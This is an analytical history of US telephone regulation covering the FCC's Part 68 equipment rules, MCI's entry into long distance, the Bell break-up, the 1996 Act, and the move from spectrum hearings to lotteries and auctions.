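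The panel also concluded, much less conveniently for Bell, that engineers could specify the harms, and the criteria for preventing them, explicitly enough for "people with normal technical competencies" to understand and follow. Knowledge of the network therefore did not have to stay inside the telephone companies. Two methods would give enough protection, alone or together: the connecting device that Bell's tariff required, and a program of published standards with properly enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel saw no technical reason why either should significantly restrict innovation, and it thought the second would give users more opportunities to innovate. It also blamed much of the dispute on poor exchange of information among telephone companies, users and manufacturers. It left the choice between the two methods to the FCC, because that choice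 depended on economics and on how the industry should be organized.

The panel's fifteen members included Jack Baird, a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, Charles Elmendorf, an assistant vice president of AT&T, and an executive from another telephone company, United Utilities. Other members came from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and the Penn Central railroad. The panel based its judgments on technical papers written by outside organizations, and these papers made up most of the existing literature on the subject. The presence of two Bell executives is a reason for some caution about the first finding, but it adds credibility to the panel's conclusion that certification would work. The study established what could go wrong on the network but did not report how often such problems had occurred.

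### Part 68

In June 1972 the FCC opened a formal inquiry, with a joint board of three federal and four state commissioners, into whether customers could do without Bell's device. Most state commissions were hostile. They kept household rates low partly by letting telephone companies charge more than cost for business equipment and extension telephones, and they feared that this income would disappear.

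In 1974, a company called Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and AT&T insisted on a connecting device. The FCC assumed that four batteries could not harm the network. But Phonemate had made a design error, and its machine could cause harm under certain conditions, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE, customer premises equipment, means telephones and other devices at the customer's end of the line). AT&T settled the dispute by supplying protective circuitry for Phonemate to build into every machine. The case showed that the danger was real and that a manufacturer could deal with it at the factory.

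The FCC adopted that approach for the whole industry in orders of 1975 and 1976, which became Part 68 of its rules. Part 68 named four harms that equipment must not cause:

- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to the company's equipment
- malfunction of its billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the user and the person at the other end of the call

The last of these followed the *Hush-A-Phone* ruling closely. A device that gave its owner's calls poor sound harmed only the two people talking, so Part 68 did not forbid it. The FCC left quality to consumer protection law and buyers' judgment.

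The technical rules set measurable limits to prevent the four harms. For example, limits on leaking current protected workers from shocks, and limits on signal power kept one customer's equipment from interfering with other lines. Any manufacturer could register a model with the FCC by showing that it met the specifications, and it did not have to register each unit separately. Unlike a company that wanted to build an interstate line, a manufacturer did not have to show that the public needed its product.

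Part 68's most important rule required telephone companies to let customers connect any registered equipment, in most cases through a standard plug and jack. A manufacturer could skip registration and sell equipment for use with Bell's device instead, but few buyers would want it. Foreign manufacturers had less choice, because by 2000 the customs service was stopping unregistered equipment at the border.

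The FCC based the first specifications largely on the telephone companies' internal standards, because hardly anyone else had the expertise. This gave Bell great influence over the content of the standard, but once the FCC had published it, Bell could not change it to suit itself or decide who had met it.

Bell's own equipment had to be registered too. The FCC reasoned that if only one side in a competitive market had to register, the other could use the standards and the complaint procedure against it. But the FCC exempted, or grandfathered, almost all the telephone companies' existing equipment, while independent manufacturers got a simplified procedure for equipment already in use. This favored Bell over its competitors, but less than West Virginia had favored its established doctors, because Bell's new models had to meet the same standard as everyone else's.

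### The court challenge

Telephone companies and state commissions challenged the program in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), before the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. All but one of the court's active judges were disqualified, reportedly because they owned AT&T stock, so the remaining judge sat with two retired judges from another circuit. The challengers argued that the states should regulate the telephones because about 97 percent of calls stayed within one state. They also argued that the FCC had ignored the cost.

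The court upheld the program by two votes to one. The same telephone made both local and interstate calls, so the states could not ban a device from local lines without also keeping it off interstate ones. Bell first estimated that the program would cost it $350 million, then lowered the estimate to $94 million for the first year after the FCC simplified the program and grandfathered existing equipment. The majority complained that Bell had not broken down even the second figure, and accepted the FCC's judgment that the benefits would exceed the costs.

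The majority also expected little effect on telephone companies' income. Its reasons were that customers had been free to buy their own equipment since 1969, that Bell said it made no profit on the connecting devices, and that independent equipment would cost more once it had protection built in.

Judge Emory Widener, in dissent, found this unconvincing. Few people would buy a telephone if they then had to rent a device to use it, he wrote, so the years since 1969 were no evidence of what would happen without the device. He cited an estimate by state regulators that open connection would cost consumers between $360 million and $740 million a year by 1980, and he thought ordinary households would pay through higher rates.

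Widener's argument about demand proved stronger, because customers did switch to buying their own equipment in large numbers. It is much harder to say whether households lost overall, because the estimate came from opponents of the program, and competition in long distance and the break-up of Bell soon changed telephone rates for other reasons. His argument was also about who should pay for cheap local service, and it did not support the claim that outside equipment was dangerous.

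Later in 1977, the Supreme Court declined to review the case. The industry made one more attempt to limit the change when the chairman of United Telecommunications proposed that every household line include one telephone owned and maintained by the telephone company. The FCC rejected the idea in August 1978. In July, more than 1.1 million of Bell's connecting devices were still in use.

### Did outside equipment damage the network?

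The best-known attempt to measure harm came before Part 68, when the state regulators' national association and seventeen state commissions used AT&T data to examine 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment. In April 1973 they announced that such equipment had clearly harmed the quality of service. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The FCC's comparison was more useful because Bell's telephones also broke down, so a list of failures in customers' equipment alone proves little. But the study could not settle whether direct connection was safe, because the tariff still required Bell's device for most electrical connections.

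Later evidence is indirect, because it comes from equipment tests rather than reports of damage to working lines. In 1997 the FCC stopped requiring equipment to pass vibration, temperature and humidity tests, because hardly any had failed them in the previous ten years. It explained in *Connection of Customer-Provided Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (1997) that solid-state circuits had made these tests unnecessary.

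The telephone companies' behavior is probably more informative. In July 1999 the FCC held public meetings on whether it still needed to run the program. Telephone companies, manufacturers and testing laboratories took part. The views that emerged were that the network still needed protection, that Part 68 contained few if any unnecessary technical requirements, and that private bodies could take over most of the FCC's work. If registered equipment had been causing serious damage, the telephone companies would have had good reason to say so and to resist any loosening of control.

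Twenty years of registered equipment disproved Bell's claim that only Bell could prevent harm to the network. But this evidence doesn't include a count of incidents before and after the network opened. It also can't show that the network would have been safe with no standard, since nearly all the equipment that customers plugged in directly had met one. The 1970 panel's warning about uncontrolled connection may well have been correct.

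### Cheaper telephones, slower rules

By 2000, shops sold basic telephones in many styles at very low prices, and customers could also buy modems, advanced telephones and equipment for people with disabilities. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) credited the Part 68 rules with creating this market, but the FCC was judging its own rules and did not show how prices had changed over time. Electronics in general became much cheaper over the same years, so some of the fall in prices would have happened anyway, perhaps even under Bell. The variety is easier to attribute to Part 68, because nearly all the equipment had previously come from a single manufacturer.

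The program's weakness was that its technical details were federal regulations, so the FCC had to publish a proposal, collect comments and issue an order to change one. An industry committee began work in September 1990 on matching American and Canadian standards so that manufacturers could test each product once. It petitioned the FCC in 1995, and the new rules were adopted in 1997 and took effect in April 1998. The change took more than seven years, although nobody opposed it when the FCC proposed it. The FCC grandfathered equipment already on the register but required everything made after May 19, 1999 to meet the new standard, so the exemption could not protect old designs for long.

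Products that did not fit the written standard had to wait for a rule change or seek a waiver. The FCC began granting waivers case by case, including for some equipment that sent high-speed data over ordinary telephone lines. Waivers let useful products reach customers sooner than rule changes would have. But manufacturers of new kinds of equipment once again needed individual permission from the FCC, which admitted that the process might be slowing innovation.

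The FCC responded by moving the technical details out of government. In the 1970s it had found no private standards bodies or laboratories with the necessary expertise, but by the late 1990s there were many. In 1998 it decided to let approved private bodies certify equipment as an alternative to its own registration. In May 2000 it proposed to end its registration of equipment and let industry set the technical criteria.

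This risked letting established companies use an industry committee to write standards that suited them. When the FCC had earlier proposed aligning the rules with Canada's, it said that industry consensus might not always serve the public interest. It now proposed to keep both the telephone companies' duty to connect compliant equipment and the prohibition on harming the network. It also proposed to review any disputed standard afresh on appeal.

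The FCC adopted the main parts of this plan in an order released in January 2001. An industry council took over the technical criteria and the list of approved equipment. A manufacturer could have a private body certify its product or issue a supplier's declaration, in which the manufacturer itself took responsibility for stating that the product met the standard.

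## Rivals enter long-distance telephony and Bell is broken up, 1956 to 1996

The government first tried to break up Bell in January 1949, when the company still decided what customers could attach to their telephones. The Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturer, Western Electric, and to split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to let other companies use its patents for a reasonable fee. The suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. Bell kept Western Electric. In return, it had to let almost anyone use its 7,820 existing patents for free, charge no more than reasonable royalties on later ones, and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

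Bell had largely chosen these terms. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs, the company's research arm, and lobbied to keep Bell whole. The Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in 1954 AT&T offered to open its patents. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell companies' exclusive supplier.

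### What the free patents did

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether a dominant company's patents hold back later inventors. They matched 4,533 patents that Bell had received before 1949 with 70,180 patents belonging to others. Each match came from the same year and technical field as the Bell patent and had been cited as often up to 1949. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so they measured later innovation by counting citations from outside companies.

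The two groups drew about the same number of citations each year until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, Bell's patents drew 17 percent more citations than they otherwise would have. Citations from individual inventors and from young, small companies rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent from everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had preferred to trade patent rights with companies that had their own patents, which put small firms at a disadvantage.

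The increase began a year before the decree, probably because news of AT&T's offer had spread. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published version, dates it to 1956 instead. The most convincing check concerns General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which the decree left out because they already had agreements with Bell. A general boom in Bell's technical fields should have led them to cite Bell's patents more too, but they did not.

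The number of new patents rose by about a quarter in narrow technical categories that contained a Bell patent, compared with similar categories that did not. This second, broader result is weaker than the first because the gap started to widen in 1953, before AT&T had offered anything. Something else was probably contributing.

Almost none of the gain came in telephone equipment, the market the suit was about. About 42 percent of Bell's patents applied mainly to telephones and telegraphs, yet nearly all the extra citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. The journal version, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), likewise found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. A company could sell a radio that used a Bell patent to anyone, but the main buyers for a telephone switch were Bell's local companies, which controlled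 about 85 percent of local service and bought from Western Electric. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless without a market. The study found no sign that Bell's own telephone patenting was slowing, which suggests that the field had not run out of ideas.

### MCI applies to build one route

The first obstacle to entering long-distance telephony had been the cost of stringing wires between cities. Microwave radio, which grew out of wartime radar, removed much of that cost by sending calls from tower to tower. In 1959 the FCC let companies build microwave systems for their own use, though only very large companies such as Boeing could afford to, according to American Heritage's *The Death of a Monopoly*. In 1966 the FCC let several users share a system, but only the established carriers could sell the service to the public.

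John Goeken sold truckers in Illinois two-way radios with a range of about fifteen miles, and he thought he could sell more if a chain of microwave towers linked Chicago and St. Louis. In 1963 he and four partners put up $600 each and sought a license for what became Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI). AT&T and Western Union opposed them. The FCC ordered a hearing in February 1966 and granted the application on August 13, 1969 (Gabel, *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*). MCI had spent six years getting permission for a single route, funded partly by its founders' credit cards.

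One reason it took so long was that AT&T had nearly all the expertise. AT&T argued that MCI could not build its system cheaply enough to offer competitive prices, and the FCC had few other sources of cost figures. American Heritage tells how Goeken walked into AT&T's New York headquarters in winter without a coat. The staff took him for an employee, and he left with an internal report that estimated much lower costs. The story may be embellished, but a less lucky applicant would have had to rebut AT&T's cost claims without seeing its internal estimates.

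The vote was four to three. *The Unraveling, Part 2*, from the same history blog as the post on Bell's equipment ban, describes how Strassburg, the FCC's telephone bureau chief, came to support MCI. He had long thought AT&T too powerful to regulate and wanted competition to weaken it. But he doubted that Goeken was a serious businessman until Manley Irwin, an economist advising the bureau, persuaded him that computer users would need services AT&T alone would never supply.

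Supporters called the license an experiment. The dissenters replied that it would set a precedent, that many others would apply, and that companies with a few scattered routes would soon demand connections to Bell's network. They were right on all three points. Within two years, 31 companies had filed 1,713 applications for 40,000 miles of microwave routes.

The FCC could not hold a hearing on each application, so in July 1970 it opened a single inquiry into all of them (FCC, 1970). In May 1971 it decided unanimously to admit new carriers to "specialized" communications, which in practice mostly meant private lines that businesses leased to connect their own offices. MCI had spent six years arguing for entry on one route, and the decision settled the same question for the whole field.

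### Execunet

A license to build towers was of little use without connections to local telephones, and Bell's companies controlled most of those connections. AT&T refused some of the connections the new carriers needed. In 1974 the FCC ordered it to provide them for every service the carriers were authorized to offer, "presently or hereafter", and a federal appeals court upheld the order.

That September MCI filed rates for a service called Execunet. According to Hagley's *Business Services*, customers dialed an authorization code on a push-button telephone and shared MCI's lines into other cities. They could reach any telephone there and paid by distance and time. MCI presented this as a way for small businesses to share private lines, but it was effectively ordinary long-distance service. At AT&T's request, the FCC rejected the rates and ordered MCI to stop, saying that its 1971 policy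 had covered only private lines.

In *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), Judge J. Skelly Wright held for the D.C. Circuit that the FCC had skipped a step required by the Communications Act. Under the act, a company with authorized lines could normally start a new service by filing a tariff. The FCC could limit the services offered over those lines only if it decided to do so when it authorized them under section 214, and in 1971 it had made no such decision. Section 214, which Congress wrote to prevent duplicate lines, therefore protected MCI even though MCI had built some. Everyone had assumed that ordinary long distance belonged to AT&T, but the FCC had never lawfully determined that a monopoly served the public.

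The court did not hold that competition was better than monopoly. It left the FCC free to restrict MCI later, after a proper proceeding.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 16, 1978. Within hours, AT&T announced that it would provide no more connections for Execunet, and in February the FCC ruled that it did not have to. MCI went back to the D.C. Circuit. Wright (1978), in *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, pointed out that AT&T had warned throughout the case that a victory for MCI would bring vigorous competition on busy routes, which could happen only if AT&T connected MCI's calls. In April the court ordered AT&T and the FCC to comply with its first ruling.

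### Bell's defense of one system

AT&T's chief executive, John deButts, argued for monopoly in a 1973 speech to the national association of state regulators. He said each Bell company had its territory to itself and answered to the public, through regulation, for everything it did there. He credited this arrangement with the network's quality, dependability and innovation, and asked for "a moratorium on further experiments in economics". His argument was a serious one, because a customer with a bad line knew whom to blame, engineers could plan the network as a whole, and a steady income paid for research at Bell Labs.

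Bell also had an argument about fairness. Long-distance callers helped pay for cheap local service. Callers on busy routes also helped pay for quiet ones, because Bell charged by distance and averaged its costs across the country. A customer paid as much for a line from Chicago to St. Louis as for one of the same length across the Great Plains, although the busier route cost Bell much less per call.

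An invented example shows why this worried Bell. Suppose a busy route carries 900 calls a day at a cost of $1 each, and a quiet route of the same length carries 100 calls at $3 each. A uniform price of $1.20 exactly covers the total cost of $1,200. A rival whose calls cost $1.10 could charge $1.15 on the busy route and take all 900, even though Bell could carry them for less. AT&T called this cream-skimming. Bell would be left with 100 calls that cost $300 and bring in $120, so it would have to raise the price on the quiet route or find the money elsewhere.

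AT&T was therefore right that MCI could profit on a busy route without being more efficient. But this is a weak reason to keep rivals out, because the government could have preserved the subsidy by making every long-distance company contribute to it. In the report behind the 1971 decision, the FCC's staff had also doubted AT&T's predictions of lost revenue. When the new carriers arrived, AT&T cut its private-line rates on busy routes and abandoned the rate averaging it had defended. It could fairly answer that averaging cannot survive once a rival undercuts it. The FCC and the Justice Department saw the cuts as an attempt to ruin the newcomers, even though competition is normally meant to lower prices.

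The claim that Bell was accountable was weaker. Strassburg had concluded from the 1949 suit that regulators could not tell whether Western Electric overcharged Bell's local companies, because there was almost no other market to compare its prices with. Regulators cannot hold a company strictly to account when they depend on it for the figures they need to judge it. A second carrier on a route at least gave the FCC another set of costs to examine.

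Bell's argument about research was stronger. The 1956 decree took away its exclusive rights to thousands of inventions, yet the staff of Bell Labs grew from about 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. The regulated monopoly did provide reliable money for research. Showalter and Edelson, in *Captured Innovation*, accept that AT&T invented a great deal but argue that it held back inventions that threatened its copper-wire telephone service. They also discuss IBM and Google, but three companies can show only that a monopolist can behave this way, not how often monopolists do.

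### The suit of 1974 and the settlement

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued Bell again, after years of complaints from its competitors. It alleged that Bell had refused to connect rival long-distance companies to its local networks, refused to connect other manufacturers' equipment, and steered its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts Bell's market share at the time at more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance service and 82 percent of equipment.

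The trial began in 1981. The Defense Department objected to a break-up, as it had in the 1950s, and the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement. William Baxter, who ran the case for the Justice Department, said he would litigate it "to the eyeballs". He believed that regulation itself gave a company reasons to monopolize. Regulators held down what Bell could earn on local calls, but Bell could use its control of local lines to win customers for long distance and equipment, where regulation was looser. In principle the FCC could have stopped this by regulating those markets more closely. But by 1981 it had spent a decade ordering Bell to connect rivals, and MCI had needed the courts to get some of its connections.

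AT&T settled on January 8, 1982. It gave up its 22 local companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection*. On January 1, 1984, they became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The settlement also lifted the 1956 decree's ban on other businesses, so AT&T could now sell computers.

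The settlement barred the regional companies from making telephone equipment and required them to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks. Execunet customers had needed to enter an authorization code, which AT&T's customers did not. Equal access let customers call through MCI or Sprint by dialing the same way they would with AT&T. The regional companies had little reason to resist, because they no longer owned a long-distance business that MCI could hurt.

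### After the break-up

In a March 2026 review of the history of telephone competition, Haigh, Rose and Sallet report that MCI and the other rivals gained market share and long-distance prices fell, but they give no figures for either change. According to American Heritage, the average price of an overseas call fell from $10.76 in 1970 to $2.18 in 1994, or about 95 percent after inflation. Some of that fall came before 1984, and better cables and satellites would have cut costs under a monopoly too. Cheaper long distance also doesn't answer Bell's point about local rates, because a household that rarely called another city could still have been worse off if its monthly bill went up.

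The equipment figures are closer to a test of the break-up itself. Bell's local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982. By 1986, after they became independent, that share had fallen to 58 percent. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. The FCC's registration program covered only equipment that customers bought for themselves, so it could not make a local company buy switches from a firm other than Western Electric while both had the same owner.

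To measure innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the settlement, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicts (margin of error 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year through 1990. The new patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches, and research spending in the industry jumped, so companies were probably not just patenting a larger share of the same work.

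Bell's own patenting fell by 24 percent, or about 107 patents a year, compared with an estimate of what it would have been without the break-up. The number of its most important patents did not fall. This is reasonably good evidence against the fear that a break-up would ruin Bell Labs, but patents filed by 1990 are not conclusive, because much of the laboratory's reputation rested on basic science such as radio astronomy and information theory. A decline in that work might take decades to appear and would hardly show in a count of patents.

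The comparison may also overstate the break-up's effect, because computer networks were spreading quickly in the 1980s and Bell may have been active in fields that were about to boom anyway. Watzinger and Schnitzer tried several other specifications and found similar results. They also studied the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, after which patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15 percent relative to other technologies. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport against competing refiners, much as Bell had used its local lines against its rivals.

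The rise in telephone patents after the break-up is consistent with the study of the 1956 decree, which had given other companies access to Bell's technology but not to its customers. The agreement between the two studies would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but they share two authors and both rely on patents.

### Local competition and the 1996 Act

After the break-up, most households still had only one local telephone company, which now belonged to a regional owner instead of AT&T. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 tried to bring competition to local service by requiring all telecommunications companies to connect their networks, so that a newcomer could reach every telephone without building a complete network. Los Angeles had voted for the same kind of connection in 1915, but its telephone companies merged instead.

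The act also required number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone number when they change companies. Without it, a business that switched to a cheaper rival had to reprint its stationery and risk losing callers, so even a much better offer might not have been worth accepting. Haigh and colleagues say that economists asked to name a regulation that worked will invariably name this one. They credit it with lower prices and, in mobile service, better quality and technology, though mobile telephones also improved for many other reasons. They also note that the government could require portability without first proving that the telephone companies had done anything wrong.

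Connection had a more disputed record. Many people regard the 1996 Act's effort to open local markets as a failure or at best a mixed success. Haigh and colleagues think this verdict is debatable, and cite evidence that connection brought in new companies and benefited consumers. They attribute the difficulty to the incumbents' incentives, since no monopoly gives up its profits willingly and it can wait while officials change jobs and political attention moves on.

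Equal access had worked under easier conditions. After 1984, a regional company that connected MCI was helping a rival of AT&T, but in 1996 Congress told local companies to connect rivals that wanted to take their customers. The local companies could dispute the price, the technical details and the timetable. Number portability left them less to dispute, since anyone could see whether a customer had kept the old number.

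Haigh and colleagues also argue that lower barriers to entry reduce the danger of regulatory capture, because an open market needs less oversight. The argument is more plausible for number portability than for connection. As long as a newcomer has to buy access from the company it competes with, a regulator will have to settle their disputes, and the incumbent will usually know more about the network than the regulator.

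## Spectrum moves from hearings to lotteries, auctions and unlicensed use, 1959 to 2026

Mobile telephone companies could bypass the local telephone monopoly because they didn't need a wire into each house. But they did need radio frequencies, and under the 1927 licensing system a company could get those only by persuading a federal commission that its plans would serve the public. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the government should sell frequencies instead.

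*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) sets out Coase's reasoning. The Supreme Court had said in 1943 that the government had to control the airwaves because only so many stations could operate without interfering with one another. Coase answered that land, labor and capital are scarce too, and prices normally determine who gets them. The government could define the right to use a frequency and sell it to the highest bidder instead of choosing the user itself. Station owners were already selling their stations with the licenses included.

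Coase saw interference as a conflict between two users, who could settle it by trade if their rights were clear, so a regulator did not need to choose the users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stronger transmitter would earn one station an extra $50,000 a year and cost its neighbor $30,000 in lost audience. If the neighbor has a right to a clear signal, the first station can pay it $40,000 to accept the interference, and both gain. If the neighbor would lose $70,000, no deal is possible and the transmitter stays as it is. An agency that tried to minimize interference would forbid the stronger transmitter in both cases, but Coase wrote that "the aim should be to maximize output."

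Coase wanted owners to be able to share a frequency, combine it with others or put it to a new use. Auctions alone would not allow this, because an FCC license fixed such things as the service, the power and the location, which left its holder little to trade.

Leo Herzel, a law student, had suggested selling licenses before Coase did, in 1951, after reading the economist Abba Lerner on how a socialist economy might use prices. Most people in the field still thought the idea absurd. When Coase presented it to the FCC in 1959, he was asked whether it was all a big joke, according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*. Dallas Smythe, an FCC chief economist, objected that markets work only where competition is close to perfect. Coase replied that government allocation also has costs and may itself encourage monopoly, so the fair comparison was between two imperfect systems.

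The technical objection was that nobody could define property in radio waves. In a 1962 study, Coase and two colleagues answered that if a signal cannot be confined within a boundary, a government agency cannot confine it either. True, but an agency can avoid many disputes by leaving wide gaps between stations, whereas owners and courts would have to measure who had trespassed on whom. Those gaps leave a lot of spectrum unused, however. Hazlett and his co-authors report that about 83 percent of local television channels were still empty after the change to digital broadcasting.

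Coase's argument dealt less with concentration. Clear rights and free trade do not stop one company from buying all the frequencies, and Moss and Fein found that lawmakers in the 1920s worried about this.

### Cellular telephones wait for a license

AT&T had offered telephones in cars since 1946, but a single powerful transmitter served a whole city, so each call tied up a channel citywide. New Yorkers could wait years for service. A cellular system divides the city into small areas, each with a weak transmitter, so that cells a few miles apart can use the same channel for different calls. A computer passes a call from one transmitter to the next as the car moves. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* puts the gain in capacity at a thousandfold.

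In 1968 the FCC opened an inquiry into taking the necessary frequencies from the upper UHF television channels, most of which were empty. Broadcasters opposed it. In 1970 the FCC set aside 64 megahertz (formerly called megacycles) for cellular service, and AT&T submitted a technical plan the next year. Motorola, the main supplier of private radio systems for users such as taxi fleets, generally wanted more frequencies for those systems, and it fought AT&T over cellular design. Small companies that already offered mobile telephone service feared that AT&T would put them out of business.

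In 1974 the FCC decided on one cellular system per city, run by the local telephone company. It opened the license to other carriers in 1975, but the small companies sued anyway because AT&T owned most of the technology. A court upheld the order in 1976 but warned that a single license per city would lead to hearings and appeals in almost every large city. AT&T had meanwhile asked to run a trial in Chicago. Motorola and the small companies opposed that too, and the FCC didn't approve it until March 1977.

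The FCC finally settled on two cellular systems per market in 1981. According to GAO's *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry* (1992), the FCC created 734 markets and reserved one license in each for the local telephone company and the other for a company with no local telephone business. The first U.S. commercial system opened in Chicago in October 1983, after Japan and the Nordic countries had opened theirs.

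Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, blames FCC indecision for delaying cellular service by seven to ten years. The record also shows that broadcasters, radio manufacturers and small carriers, all of which had something to lose, could each hold up a decision at little cost to themselves, while nobody represented future cellular customers at the hearings.

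The reserved license gave the telephone companies a head start. Few companies qualified for it in any one city, and those that did usually formed a partnership. Many companies applied for the other license, and the FCC at first held hearings to compare them. The telephone companies therefore generally opened a year or two earlier. Hausman finds that this did no lasting harm, because rivals could resell the telephone company's service until their own networks were ready, and by 1996 many had overtaken it. His finding deserves some weight, although he had testified for local telephone companies in another FCC proceeding. In Boston and Washington, regulators didn't let the telephone company open until its competitor could, which removed the head start but delayed service for customers.

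### What the delay cost

Hausman estimated the cost of the delay using prices and subscriber numbers for the thirty largest markets from 1989 to 1993. A 10 percent higher price went with about 5 percent fewer subscribers. From this he calculated consumer surplus, the amount customers would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay, at about $50 billion a year in 1994 dollars, with a large standard error of $23 billion. A more cautious version, which assumes demand falls along a straight line as prices rise, gave $24 billion.

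He then asked what customers lost in 1983 because cellular service had not already existed for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Demand and price as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher, with demand lower as a result | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 percent higher and subscribers at half the 1994 level | $16.7 billion |

For the whole delay, Hausman suggests a total closer to $100 billion. An earlier study he cites reached $85 billion for a ten-year delay.

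Even the lowest figure in the table is probably too high for 1983. It assumes half as many subscribers as in 1994, but Davis reports that the industry reached its first million only in 1987, four years after it opened. An earlier start would have brought the growth forward, but early telephones were expensive and bulky, and cheaper electronics would not have arrived any sooner. The estimate also depends on demand at prices that no company charged. Hausman found demand so unresponsive to price that the usual formula gives an infinite benefit, so he had to stop counting at the 1985 price. These problems do not undermine his main point that keeping a popular service off the market harms customers far more than somewhat high prices do, because they lose all of its value.

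### Hearings give way to lotteries

The FCC used comparative hearings to award cellular licenses in the thirty largest markets, which drew 194 applications. The next thirty markets drew 396 and the thirty after that drew 567, and every application contained a detailed engineering plan that the staff had to review. Congress had refused the FCC's request for auctions but authorized lotteries in 1981, and the FCC began using lotteries in 1984. Commissioner Quello accepted them for smaller markets partly because nobody had yet applied there "under false pretenses."

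Lotteries removed the advantage of having the best lawyers, but they attracted people who had no intention of running a telephone company. People filed more than 90,000 applications for markets 91 to 305. Applicants were supposed to prove they could build a network, so firms known as application mills sold them the paperwork. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, counts nearly 400,000 applications in all and estimates that people wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on them. The Treasury gave up several times that amount by not selling the licenses.

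Lottery winners included a beauty salon owner, a group of dentists and a man in a mobile home in the Oregon woods, according to RCR Wireless, a trade publication. One buyer of licenses recalled offering a winner who hoped for $100,000 seven times that amount. Telephone companies eventually acquired the licenses, and private sellers kept the proceeds. Resale also undid the separation of the two licenses. In 1985 a telephone company, Pactel, bought a stake in the San Francisco license meant for a company outside the telephone business, and many similar purchases followed.

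The resales helped answer a common objection to auctions, that companies would pass the cost of a license on to customers. In theory they would not, because a past payment does not change a company's most profitable price. *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services* (Kwerel 2000) tested this with cellular prices from the thirty largest markets. Average prices were 12 percent lower in the three years after a license's first sale than in the three years before, while prices in markets without a sale fell 10 percent. When the comparison was limited to one year before and after, prices fell 5 percent in markets with a sale and 8 percent in those without. Kwerel worked for the FCC and called the analysis preliminary, but the differences are small and point in opposite directions. Free licenses seem to have enriched their first owners without making calls cheaper.

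### How the auctions work

Congress authorized spectrum auctions in the 1993 budget law, when it wanted the revenue. The law exempted broadcast licenses and all renewals, so incumbents kept the licenses they had received for free, while newcomers to mobile service had to pay.

The FCC's usual method was the simultaneous ascending auction, which offers many licenses at once. In each round, companies can raise the bid on any license, and bidding stays open on all of them until a round passes with no new bids. A company that stops bidding loses its right to bid later, so companies can't wait to see what others do.

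Suppose three companies each want one of two similar licenses, North and South. Company A would pay up to $10 million, B up to $8 million and C up to $6 million, and bids rise in steps of $1 million. A leads on North and B on South, each at $5 million.

1. C bids $6 million on North.
2. A now finds South cheaper and takes the lead there at $6 million.
3. B bids $7 million on North.
4. C would now have to bid $8 million on North or $7 million on South. Both are more than it would pay, so it stops, and the auction ends.

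The two companies that value the licenses most have won them, at nearly equal prices. If the FCC had sold North first, the bidders would have had to guess what South would cost. Selling both at once works less well for a company that needs both licenses, since it may win one and then find the other too expensive.

The FCC opened its first auction on July 25, 1994, offering ten national licenses for advanced paging. The auction took 47 rounds and raised $617 million, but cellular telephones soon made paging unprofitable. By March 1995 the FCC had sold 99 licenses for personal communications services (PCS), a new set of mobile telephone frequencies, for $7 billion. By the end of 2008 it had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion.

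### Buying a license to keep a rival out

An auction gives a license to the company that will gain the most from it, which may not be the company that would serve the public best. Suppose a lone incumbent earns $100 million, but if a newcomer buys a second license, competition will cut prices and each company will earn $40 million. The newcomer will bid no more than $40 million. The incumbent would lose $60 million if the newcomer won, so it can outbid the newcomer even if it plans to leave the frequencies unused. The bids don't include what customers would have gained from lower prices.

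Bidding to keep a newcomer out is harder where there are several incumbents, because each would prefer that another pay for it. Still, the Justice Department warned the FCC in 2013 that large carriers might bid for this reason. The 2008 auction of former television frequencies fits that warning. Lev-Ram (2008) reports that Verizon bid about $9.5 billion of the $19.6 billion total. AT&T spent another $6.6 billion, while the regional carriers Alltel and Leap won nothing, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Verizon Wireless, AT&T win big in airwave auction*. But Verizon and AT&T also had the most customers and so the greatest use for more capacity, so the result doesn't show why they bid.

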